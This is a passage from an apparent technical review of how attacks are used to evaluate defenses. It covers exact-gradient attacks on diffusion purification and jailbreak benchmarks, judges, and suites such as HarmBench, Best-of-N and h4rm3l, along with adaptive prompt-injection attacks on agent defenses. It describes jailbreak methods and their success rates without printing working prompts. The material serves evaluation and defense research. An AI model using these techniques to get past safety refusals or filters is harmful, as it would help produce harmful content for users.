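Replacing the loss or adding steps helps little if the program computes the wrong gradient. Attacks on diffusion purification had this problem. This defense adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model should restore the picture.

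DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), that figure came from AutoAttack with estimated gradients. The designers used an estimate because removing the noise takes dozens of passes through a large network, and ordinary gradient computation stores the intermediate results of every pass in memory. Their adjoint method approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backward. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the adjoint method because its accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and *ADBM* (2024) found that the attacks proposed to replace it were still insufficient.

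Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient with a technique called checkpointing. On the forward pass, the program saves only the image xₜ and the random noise zₜ at each step. On the backward pass, it recomputes one purification step D at a time and applies the chain rule:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ.

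In a test on another type of purifier, this doubled the running time but kept the use of graphics memory constant. Ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps, and that defense uses 1,500. Du and colleagues then attacked DiffPure's purifier on 510 CIFAR-10 images, with the usual limit of 8/255:

| Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, which treats purification as doing nothing | 86.08% |
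| Adjoint method, as DiffPure's designers reported | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack*, a 2023 attack with a surrogate loss | 61.57% |
| Exact gradient | 42.75% |

BPDA was off by at least 43 points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that a diffusion purifier, unlike blurring or JPEG compression, substantially changes even clean images, so the identity function is a poor substitute for it. Adaptive AutoAttack's small convolutional substitutes seem unlikely to imitate a diffusion model either. A search using them would probably rank attacks by how well they worked with a bad gradient.

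Even with exact gradients, evaluators must decide how to count success against a random defense. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that earlier tests purified each adversarial image only once. If an image fools the defense on 30% of random draws, an attacker who may submit it ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. When *DiffBreak* counts such repeated attempts, the defense collapses. Du and colleagues instead average the classifier's output over 50 purifications, which would normally classify the same image correctly. Their figures therefore apply to a defender who can run 50 purifications per image.

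EOT may also be the wrong way to handle this randomness. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over all random draws can make the attack ineffective, and they target the more vulnerable draws instead.

Papers from 2026 differ in how they test purification defenses. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients and 200 steps of PGD, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defenses. *PurSAMERE* (2026) instead uses BPDA, and reports 69.08% accuracy, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) also uses BPDA, because exact gradients take too much computation. Given the 43-point error on DiffPure, BPDA results like these need a test with exact gradients before anyone relies on them.

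The gradient is even harder to compute correctly when a purifier itself runs gradient descent on the image, because the attacker has to differentiate through those inner gradients too. *TARO* (2026) warns that code that treats the inner gradients as constants omits part of the true gradient, so the test is no longer a real white-box attack.

Using the exact gradient doesn't guarantee that an attack reaches full strength either. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another. Even when the attack could change each color value by half its range, about a third of the decisions stayed correct. As with the error-correcting codes, accuracy that high at such a large limit suggests that the attack is still too weak.

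### Breaks that search reproduces and breaks it misses

Automated search does well when a known attack would work with the right loss or settings, or with the right layer removed. It found an objective close to the designers' own on the Stutz defense, and it could have tuned PGD against the ensemble of disagreeing networks. Search can also refute a defense's claim without matching the expert's attack. On Hu's detector, the difference between 3.07% and 0% hardly matters because either figure shows that the defense fails.

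Missing an attack is a serious failure when it makes a weak defense look strong. On A9, the right attack was in the search space, but the time limit excluded it. Replacing CrossMax with an average, or writing a loss for one particular detector, requires a part that nobody had put into the search space. With diffusion purification, the program needs correct gradients before it can compare attacks properly. Language-model agents that write attack code can add missing parts themselves, so the search need not stay limited to a fixed space.

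## Standard attack suites for jailbreak defenses

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that check the request or the answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. As with images, a defense is only as credible as the attacks tried on it, but the threat model and the measure of success are much less clearly defined for jailbreaks.

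An attack on an image can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses gradients only to choose which token replacements to try, which is slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that making one test prompt against a model with seven billion parameters takes 20 minutes on a data-center graphics card.

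There is also no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the task as finding a prompt P, of any length, for which

JUDGE( LLM(P), G ) = true,

where G is the harmful goal. P doesn't have to resemble the original request, so nothing corresponds to ε = 8/255. A benchmark can restrict the attacker's access instead. JailbreakBench, for example, doesn't let attackers change the developer's standing instructions to the model or write the beginning of its answer.

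The judge is the model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. A successful attack on an image classifier is easy to verify because image test sets come with the correct labels. With a perfect judge, a measured attack success rate would be a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve. Real judges sometimes label harmless answers as harmful, so the measured rate can also be too high.

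### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, which made their results almost impossible to compare. HarmBench offers a common set of 510 harmful requests. Of these, 400 are text only: 200 ordinary requests, 100 for copyrighted material and 100 that come with background text. The other 110 include an image. Designers of attacks and defenses may tune their methods on 100 requests but not on the remaining 410.

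The first study ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Some of the text attacks optimize the prompt directly, some have a second language model write and refine it, and others use templates written by people. The unaltered request serves as a baseline. The defenses are all built into the models, mainly through training, so the study doesn't cover separate filters.

HarmBench also standardizes settings that earlier papers had left open. The model always picks the most probable next token and writes 512 tokens. With older scoring rules that look for certain phrases, changing only the length of the answer could shift the success rate by up to 30%. For most requests, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the task judges whether the attack succeeded. It counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the answer is wrong, so that a model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

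Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no attack had a high success rate on all of them. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. GCG succeeded only 5.9% of the time on a model the team had trained against it, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B. The training helped less against attacks in which another language model writes the prompts, so testing only with GCG would have overestimated its benefit.

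### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests. It is closely modeled on RobustBench and reuses its leaderboard code. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. Some of Llama-2's apparent robustness may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

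Chao and colleagues standardize the defenses, the judge and the settings, but not the attacks, because they expect a good attack to differ from one defense to the next. Anyone who submits an attack also submits its prompts, so that others can rerun them. The first release covered four attacks, five defenses and four models:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in which a second model refines the prompt | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
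| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular template written by people | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A tuned template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

On Llama-2, the first three attacks together succeeded on 3% of the requests and the fourth succeeded on 90%, so a suite without the fourth would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

Chao and colleagues tested the defenses by replaying prompts that had been optimized against the undefended models. SmoothLLM, which queries the model with ten randomly altered copies of the prompt, reduced the fourth attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 90% to zero. They warn that replaying prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and that a proper test needs an attack adapted to the defense.

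Results from HarmBench and JailbreakBench aren't interchangeable. GCG succeeded on 31.8% of requests to Llama 2 7B in HarmBench but only 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute JailbreakBench's lower GCG figures mainly to its harder requests and stricter judge. The model's answers in JailbreakBench were also shorter, at 150 tokens.

In 2026, researchers still use both benchmarks, but often only parts of them. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* tests a new judge on HarmBench's human-labeled answers, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of combined defenses, uses HarmBench's judge after comparing it with three others. The first studies tested models that are now old, so the success rates they reported are mainly of historical interest.

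### How judges change the result

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 answers:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers called harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
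| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

They chose Llama-3-70B, partly because its weights are public and it can't change without notice. HarmBench's judge did badly mainly on 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and it does better on other sets of answers. In the *CASCADE* study, it agreed with people on 82% of answers in one setting and 90% in another, more than any of its three competitors.

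*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge affects the measured attack success rate. On 596 answers, HarmBench's judge identified 97% of the harmful ones, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The published figures imply an attack success rate on these answers of 53% with HarmBench's judge and 3% with the weakest small model, compared with 45% by human judgment.

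Simple phrase matching can also show a high attack success rate when no attack was used. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for unaltered requests, each sent several times. Searching for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while a language model judge gave 50% and an informal manual review gave 42%. Phrase matching isn't always this inaccurate. On HarmBench's labeled answers, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that it scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own judge scored between 0.54 and 0.79, depending on the language model behind it.

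*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result, using 6,642 human labels of answers to HarmBench requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four published judges were on average only slightly better than chance. However, people labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize, so the judges' accuracy on all answers should be higher. The result is still a serious problem for attack evaluation, because only flagged answers count as successes.

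### From a suite to an ensemble

A suite of attacks becomes an ensemble if the evaluator counts a request as broken when any attack succeeds on it. Suppose three attacks each try the same ten requests:

| Attack | Requests broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
| C | 8, 9 | 20% |
| Average of the three | – | 30% |
| Ensemble | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 70% |

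The ensemble's rate is usually more realistic than the average, because an attacker can try all three attacks. If the evaluator adds a fourth attack that never works, the average falls from 30% to 22.5% and the model looks safer, while the ensemble's rate stays at 70%. HarmBench ranks models by the average.

The gap is large even between versions of a single attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR with three different instructions for the attacking model on 100 HarmBench requests. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 69% of the requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They also tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then makes the request in it. The average success rate was 16%, the best setting reached 81%, and at least one setting succeeded on each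 of the 100 requests. But the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so it used no cipher, and the result mostly shows that Mistral-7B refuses very little.

Ensembles of jailbreaks have a problem that image ensembles don't, because every additional attack gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a share q of harmless answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is

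1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, 36 attempts at a request have a 30% chance of producing at least one false flag, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. This problem especially affects attacks that sample many random variants of a prompt. Researchers can address it by manually checking at least one flagged answer for each request, or by requiring several flagged answers before counting the request as broken. Maple and colleagues used HarmBench's judge and don't mention a manual check, so some of the 100 requests may not really have been broken.

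### Jailbreak Foundry: from papers to runnable attacks

A suite goes out of date as researchers publish new attacks, and adding each one by hand takes an engineer's time. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, have language models do this work:

1. A planner reads the paper, and the official code if there is any, and writes a specification of the attack's steps, prompts and settings.
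2. A coder turns the specification into a module for a shared library, which already handles tasks such as querying models and keeping logs.
3. An auditor compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the coder revises the module, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program runs the attack under the paper's original conditions as far as possible. If the success rate is more than 10 points below the published one, another agent gets one attempt to repair the module.

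Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average makes the system look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical difference was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. The repair step also raises the average, since it applies only to attacks that came out too weak. Without it, the average would have been one to two points below the published rates.

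Papers often leave out details needed to reproduce an attack. For five attacks, the system reached an average success rate of 86.3% with the official code and 66.5% from the paper alone, compared with 77.0% reported in the original papers. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable code. If the system reproduces an attack too weakly, every model in the suite looks safer than it is, and nobody will notice without a published figure for comparison.

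Building a module took 28.2 minutes on average, and 82% of runs finished within an hour. On a sample of 12 attacks, the process used 3.86 million tokens per attack. About 3.24 million of these were cached tokens, which are cheaper because the language model has already processed them.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The open model gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average attack success rate, 9%, and half of the attacks never succeeded against it. But one attack, which hides the request in a multi-step puzzle, succeeded 82% of the time, so the ensemble of all 30 attacks succeeds at least that often. For GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5% and the strongest attack succeeded 94% of the time.

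The system doesn't yet cover attacks that need a model's gradients, such as GCG. It reads papers and code from strangers, who could plant instructions in them to mislead the agents. Fang and colleagues list protection against this as future work.

### Paper2Skill: reusable instructions instead of code

*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) converts each attack paper into instructions for a language model instead of new code. A language model first extracts the attack's steps, conditions and permitted variations from the paper and links each claim to the passage that supports it. A program with fixed rules then turns this record into a package of instructions called a Skill. For each harmful request, another language model follows the Skill to write the test messages, and shared code sends them to the target.

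For six attacks with published figures, the average success rate was 72.65%, compared with 72.86% in the original papers. This average is even less informative, because individual results ranged from 34 percentage points below the published figures to 37.5 above them. By this measure, Jailbreak Foundry reproduces attacks more faithfully, though the two studies used different attacks and targets.

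Building a Skill took about 33,000 tokens per paper, less than a hundredth of Jailbreak Foundry's total, but writing the messages for each test case took another 70,000 tokens on average, or about seven million for 100 requests. Skills therefore save the most tokens for someone trying many attacks on a few requests, or reusing the same messages on many models. A Skill prepares all its messages in advance, so it can't reproduce attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

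### Adaptive attacks on 12 defenses

Fixed suites may miss attacks that would work against a particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by attacking 12 published defenses with general methods tuned to each one. Two of the defenses target jailbreaks and the other ten target prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

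The team chose from four kinds of attack for each defense:

- GCG, the gradient attack, which they used on only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model sees the defended system's response and a score, tries again up to five times per session, and updates its weights over many sessions.
- An evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites the best attempts so far and another scores the results, for up to 800 queries.
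- A competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the 12 defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks exceeded 90% on most of them. On HarmBench requests, attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded at rates of 98% and 100% against the two jailbreak defenses. The team checked the successful attacks by hand because automated attacks sometimes exploited the scoring instead of breaking the defense.

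The next table compares the attack success rates of the search and a single fixed attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars.

| Defense against prompt injection | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
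| Repeating the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI, a detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor, a detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defense, so it couldn't show whether any defense helped. The search did find differences, which suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard offered some protection. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would produce high success rates on this model too. The table's fixed attack is a single template, so the comparison doesn't show how a broad suite would have done.

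People did even better as a group. Both people and the search attempted 29 scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares a large group with a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### The case for fixed suites

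A fixed suite can consist of stored prompts or of attack programs that run afresh on each model. AutoAttack is the second kind and computes new adversarial images for every classifier. HarmBench's optimization attacks similarly search for new prompts against each open model. Replaying stored prompts is a much weaker test, especially if the developer has seen them. The popular template in JailbreakBench succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to the GPT models, probably because OpenAI had blocked it. Nasr and colleagues criticize both kinds of test because stored prompts can't adapt, and general attack programs usually run with small budgets and aren't tailored to the defense.

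They warn that the results of their own adaptive evaluation can't be used to rank the defenses, because they followed each defense's original set-up and chose the attack they thought most promising against it. A suite that tests every model with the same requests, attacks and judge allows such a ranking, although the ranking holds only for those attacks.

Fixed suites also require much less computation than searching for new attacks. In JailbreakBench, GCG used 256,000 queries for each request, while replaying one of its finished prompts takes a single query. A developer can rerun a fixed suite after every change to a model, but it isn't practical to run a new optimization or hire hundreds of people each time.

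Developers can run a suite repeatedly for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. If a stored attack prompt failed on last month's model but works on this month's, the developer has found a specific, reproducible problem. The judge and settings must stay the same between runs, or a change in scoring could look like a change in the model. Fang and colleagues plan versioned releases of their suite for this purpose.

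A fixed suite can also supply the parts of an adaptive evaluation that should stay the same. Nasr and colleagues tested the two jailbreak defenses on HarmBench's requests and used its judge as part of the attacker's score, but they let the attacker write any prompt. JailbreakBench similarly accepts new attacks designed for a particular defense and scores them all with one judge, which attackers may not use while preparing their prompts.

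## Random augmentation and composed prompt changes as automated jailbreak tests

The simplest program for writing new jailbreak prompts makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as altering a few letters. These changes are called augmentations. The program sends each version to the model and counts the attack as successful if any answer is harmful. The attack needs no gradients or second language model, and it uses the model's answers only to check whether it has succeeded. Any more elaborate search should at least outperform this baseline.

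### Twenty-five random changes per request

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared six types of augmentation. Three insert a random string at the start, at the end or at a random position. The other three replace, insert or delete single characters throughout the request. The number of characters inserted, replaced or deleted is 5% of the request's length, so the request usually stays readable. The team tried 25 augmented versions of each of 450 harmful requests on 17 open models, including three with added defenses. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating an unchanged request would have produced the same answer.

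The augmentations raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Changing single characters worked better than inserting a string, in some cases about twice as well. Vega and colleagues suspect that altered letters split words into unusual tokens that the safety training didn't cover.

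Larger models tended to be safer, but not consistently. The attack success rate was 23 points lower on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 than on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but the largest Phi 3 model was less safe than the smallest. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, made little difference at 8 bits. At 4 bits, several models became less safe, and the success rate on Llama 3 rose by 10.5 points. Qwen 2 appeared to become safer at 4 bits, but probably only because its answers got worse.

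Defenses had the largest effect. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to produce nonsense when it starts on harmful content, lowered the success rate on Mistral 7B by 56 percentage points. A Zephyr model adversarially trained against 20-token GCG suffixes resisted random suffixes of about that length or longer, but its resistance weakened for shorter ones. Adversarially trained image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern, resisting only changes no larger than those in training. Zephyr also refused more harmless requests when they ended in a long random string, so it may have learned to refuse anything with such an ending.

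When the models sampled their answers at random, as chatbots normally do, simply repeating the unchanged request raised the success rate. Adding augmentations then mostly lowered it, although deleting characters still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. In this study, much of the benefit of augmentation seems to come from producing varied answers when the model would otherwise give the same one each time.

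### Best-of-N with up to 10,000 tries

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used stronger changes and many more tries. Their program shuffles letters within words, randomizes capitals and alters some characters, all in the same prompt. It tries up to N versions of each request and stops at the first success. These are the success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with the total cost of the longest run:

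| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Cost at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

A single unchanged request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Augmentation helped much more than in the earlier study. With 500 tries, its success rate was 3.5 times that of repeating the unchanged request on two of the models and 22 times on a third. Stronger changes and more tries may explain the difference.

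The listed cost of about $9 for 100 tries on GPT-4o is probably too low. Hughes and colleagues list costs in proportion to the number of tries, but the program stops working on a request once a try succeeds. The first 100 tries therefore cover many more requests than the last 100, and should account for a larger share of the $866 total.

A prompt that succeeds once usually fails when it is sent again. When the team resent successful text prompts, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 15% on the two Gemini models to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team found no pattern that separated successful changes from failed ones. The attack works by sampling many times from a distribution of answers that includes a few harmful ones.

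### Why success rises slowly with more tries

The chance of at least one success in N independent tries follows the same formula as a judge's false successes. With a chance of p per try, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. Measured success rates rise much more slowly. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 41% at 100 tries to 63% at 1,000.

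The formula may hold for each request separately, but p differs between requests. Suppose that the average chance per try is 1% in each of these three sets:

| Chance per try | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1.9% for half the requests, 0.1% for the rest | 1% | 47% | 82% |
| 10% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 10% | 10% |

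If 100 tries have failed on a request, it is probably one of the hard ones, so the next 100 are less likely to succeed than the first 100 were. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the success rate for 1,000 tries from the average success rate for a single try alone. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. When they ranked requests by the number of tries needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8.

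They describe the overall curve with a power law for the attack success rate, or ASR:

−ln(ASR) = a · N^(−b).

Under this law, each tenfold increase in N multiplies −ln(ASR) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln(ASR) is 0.887 at 100 tries and 0.467 at 1,000, a factor of 0.53. Applying this factor again gives 0.246, or a success rate of 78.2% at 10,000 tries, and the measured rate was 78.0%. Across all the text models, forecasts from 1,000 tries to 10,000 were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and they were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

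Such a curve can arise when requests vary in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's chance of success as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. With parameters α and β, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries is roughly proportional to N^(−α) when N is large. Once most requests have been broken, −ln(ASR) nearly equals this share, so it also roughly follows a power law.

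*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured curves follow a clean power law. It attributes their faster rise at large N to the limited number of requests in the datasets. A finite set has a hardest request, and once N is large compared with the number of tries that request typically needs, the share of requests still unbroken falls exponentially. Forecasting far beyond the measured range is therefore risky, even if the curve has looked straight.

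Evaluators can estimate success at smaller values of N without running the attack again. If a request has k successes among M stored answers, a random selection of N of them contains at least one success with probability

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from M. With one success among ten stored answers, five random answers include it half the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this predicts an attacker's success only if the stored answers come from genuinely different attempts. If the prompt never changes and neither the model nor its defense has any randomness, 1,000 tries are really one.

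### How repeated tries multiply the judge's errors

Over thousands of tries, even a very accurate judge can report a success that didn't happen. If it mislabels 0.1% of a model's refusals as successes, independently, 1,000 tries produce at least one false success in 63% of runs. With 10,000 tries, a false success is almost certain. To keep the risk below 5% over 10,000 tries, the judge could mislabel at most about one refusal in 195,000. The real risk may be lower because errors are rarely independent, and a judge that recognizes one plain refusal will probably recognize the next thousand.

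Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. Their program ignored flagged answers that were short, largely repeated the request or contained only an attempt to decode the garbled text. The researchers then read every answer that was still flagged and removed the false successes. They counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete. These checks make the success rates much more credible but bias them downward. The program stops at the first flag it doesn't ignore, so if that flag is false, the request counts as unbroken without using its remaining tries. This partly explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off.

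Vega and colleagues instead count an attack as successful only if the judge flags more than a certain share of the 25 answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. If one flag is enough, 25 refusals are wrongly counted as a success 72% of the time, but if three are needed, this falls to 13%. However, an attack that gets only one or two truly harmful answers then counts as a failure. They chose a separate threshold for each type of augmentation, using a human study of 1,220 examples to balance the two kinds of error.

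Another remedy, proposed in *The Great Pretender* (2026), is to ask the judge about the same answer several times and count the answer only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes random errors by the judge, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently misclassifies an answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports each judge's false-positive rate alongside its accuracy, so an evaluator can estimate the effect of false positives before choosing N.

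Without human checks, judge errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of 6,642 flagged answers harmful (22%), although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

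The study recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. If 22% of flags were correct and the errors were independent, 13 flagged answers would give a 95% chance that at least one was harmful. But the study found requests on which several judges agreed and were wrong, so extra flags on such a request add little evidence.

### Newer models and deployed defenses

Random changes still worked on some newer models. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran Best-of-N with 100 tries on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from 2025. It succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests with the smaller model and 71% with the larger one. On GPT-4o it reached 54.5%, close to the 49% that Hughes and colleagues had measured. The paper's figures may be somewhat too high because an automated judge, Llama Guard 4, scored the answers, and a single flagged answer counted as a success. An attack that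 combined random changes with rewriting and a structured template succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 tries.

Hughes and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered the success rate of Best-of-N at 10,000 tries from 94% on an undefended Llama model to 52%. Against Cygnet, a commercial system with further undisclosed defenses, the success rate was 5%, but it rose to 67% after the researchers adapted the system prompt. In 90% of the flagged Cygnet answers, the defense activated only after the model had written something harmful. A filter that stops an answer partway can therefore still fail if the judge counts partial information.

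A deployed service can also respond to repeated harmful requests with rate limits, warnings or account suspension, as He and colleagues point out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because of frequent account suspensions. Success rates at 10,000 tries are therefore more relevant to open models, or to developers testing their own models, than to outsiders attacking a monitored service.

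### h4rm3l: attacks as programs

Random augmentation draws from a fixed set of small changes and doesn't use past successes to choose later ones. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) search over larger combinations of changes using *h4rm3l*, a small programming language built on Python. An attack in h4rm3l is a chain of text operations, each applied to the output of the one before, so all of them contribute to one prompt. In the chains of attacks found by search for text classifiers, by contrast, every attack restarts from the original text.

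The operations include encoding, translating or rephrasing the request, rearranging its parts, and placing it in a role-playing frame. Two generic operations can add any text or run any Python function, so the language can express every text transformation. The search then works as follows:

1. Choose 15 programs from a pool of examples, which starts with known attacks.
2. Show them to a language model and have it write 20 new programs.
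3. Run each valid program on five harmful requests and have GPT-4 judge the answers.
4. Add the programs that score above the pool's average, and repeat.

Doumbouya and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples: at random, by their own success rates, and by the success rates of the programs they had inspired. Choosing by their own success rates worked best. In round t, a program with success rate s gets a random weight from a beta distribution with mean s and variance

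s(1 − s) / (λt + 1),

where λ is a constant. Early in the search, the weights vary widely and weak programs still have a chance. Later they stay close to s, so the search concentrates on strong programs.

Against GPT-4o, the best 20 programs averaged over 80% success by the tenth round. That figure alone is weak evidence because each program's score comes from only five requests. A program with a true success rate of 50% has a 19% chance (6/32) of succeeding on at least four of the five. Among 200 such programs, about 38 would score 80% or more by luck.

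A later test on 50 requests is more reliable. It included the ten best programs found for each of six models and 22 existing attacks:

| Target | Highest success rate | Lead over the best existing attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 50 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 32 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 10 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 42 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 46 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% | 42 points |

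The Claude figures come from a harder test because Anthropic noticed the harmful output during the search and added filters to the researchers' account before the final measurements. All the figures depend on a judge whose "harmful" verdicts were right only 72% of the time on a sample of 122 answers. A search that rewards these verdicts may favor programs that mislead the judge.

The model that wrote the attack programs did much better with ready-made parts written by people. When Doumbouya and colleagues allowed only the two generic operations, the language could still express every attack, but the best programs averaged less than 70% on GPT-4o even after 80 rounds.

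Each round takes up to 20 × 5 = 100 target queries and as many judge calls, plus the work of writing the programs. Ten rounds on GPT-4o take at most 1,000 target queries. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B needed more than 60 rounds, or about 6,000 queries, to reach an average of 80%. A finished program can attack a new request with a single target query, whereas Best-of-N starts again for each request and could use 15,900 queries for 100 tries on each of 159 requests. But the best programs for one model often worked poorly on others, so a new model may need a new search.

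### Random and guided search with equal budgets

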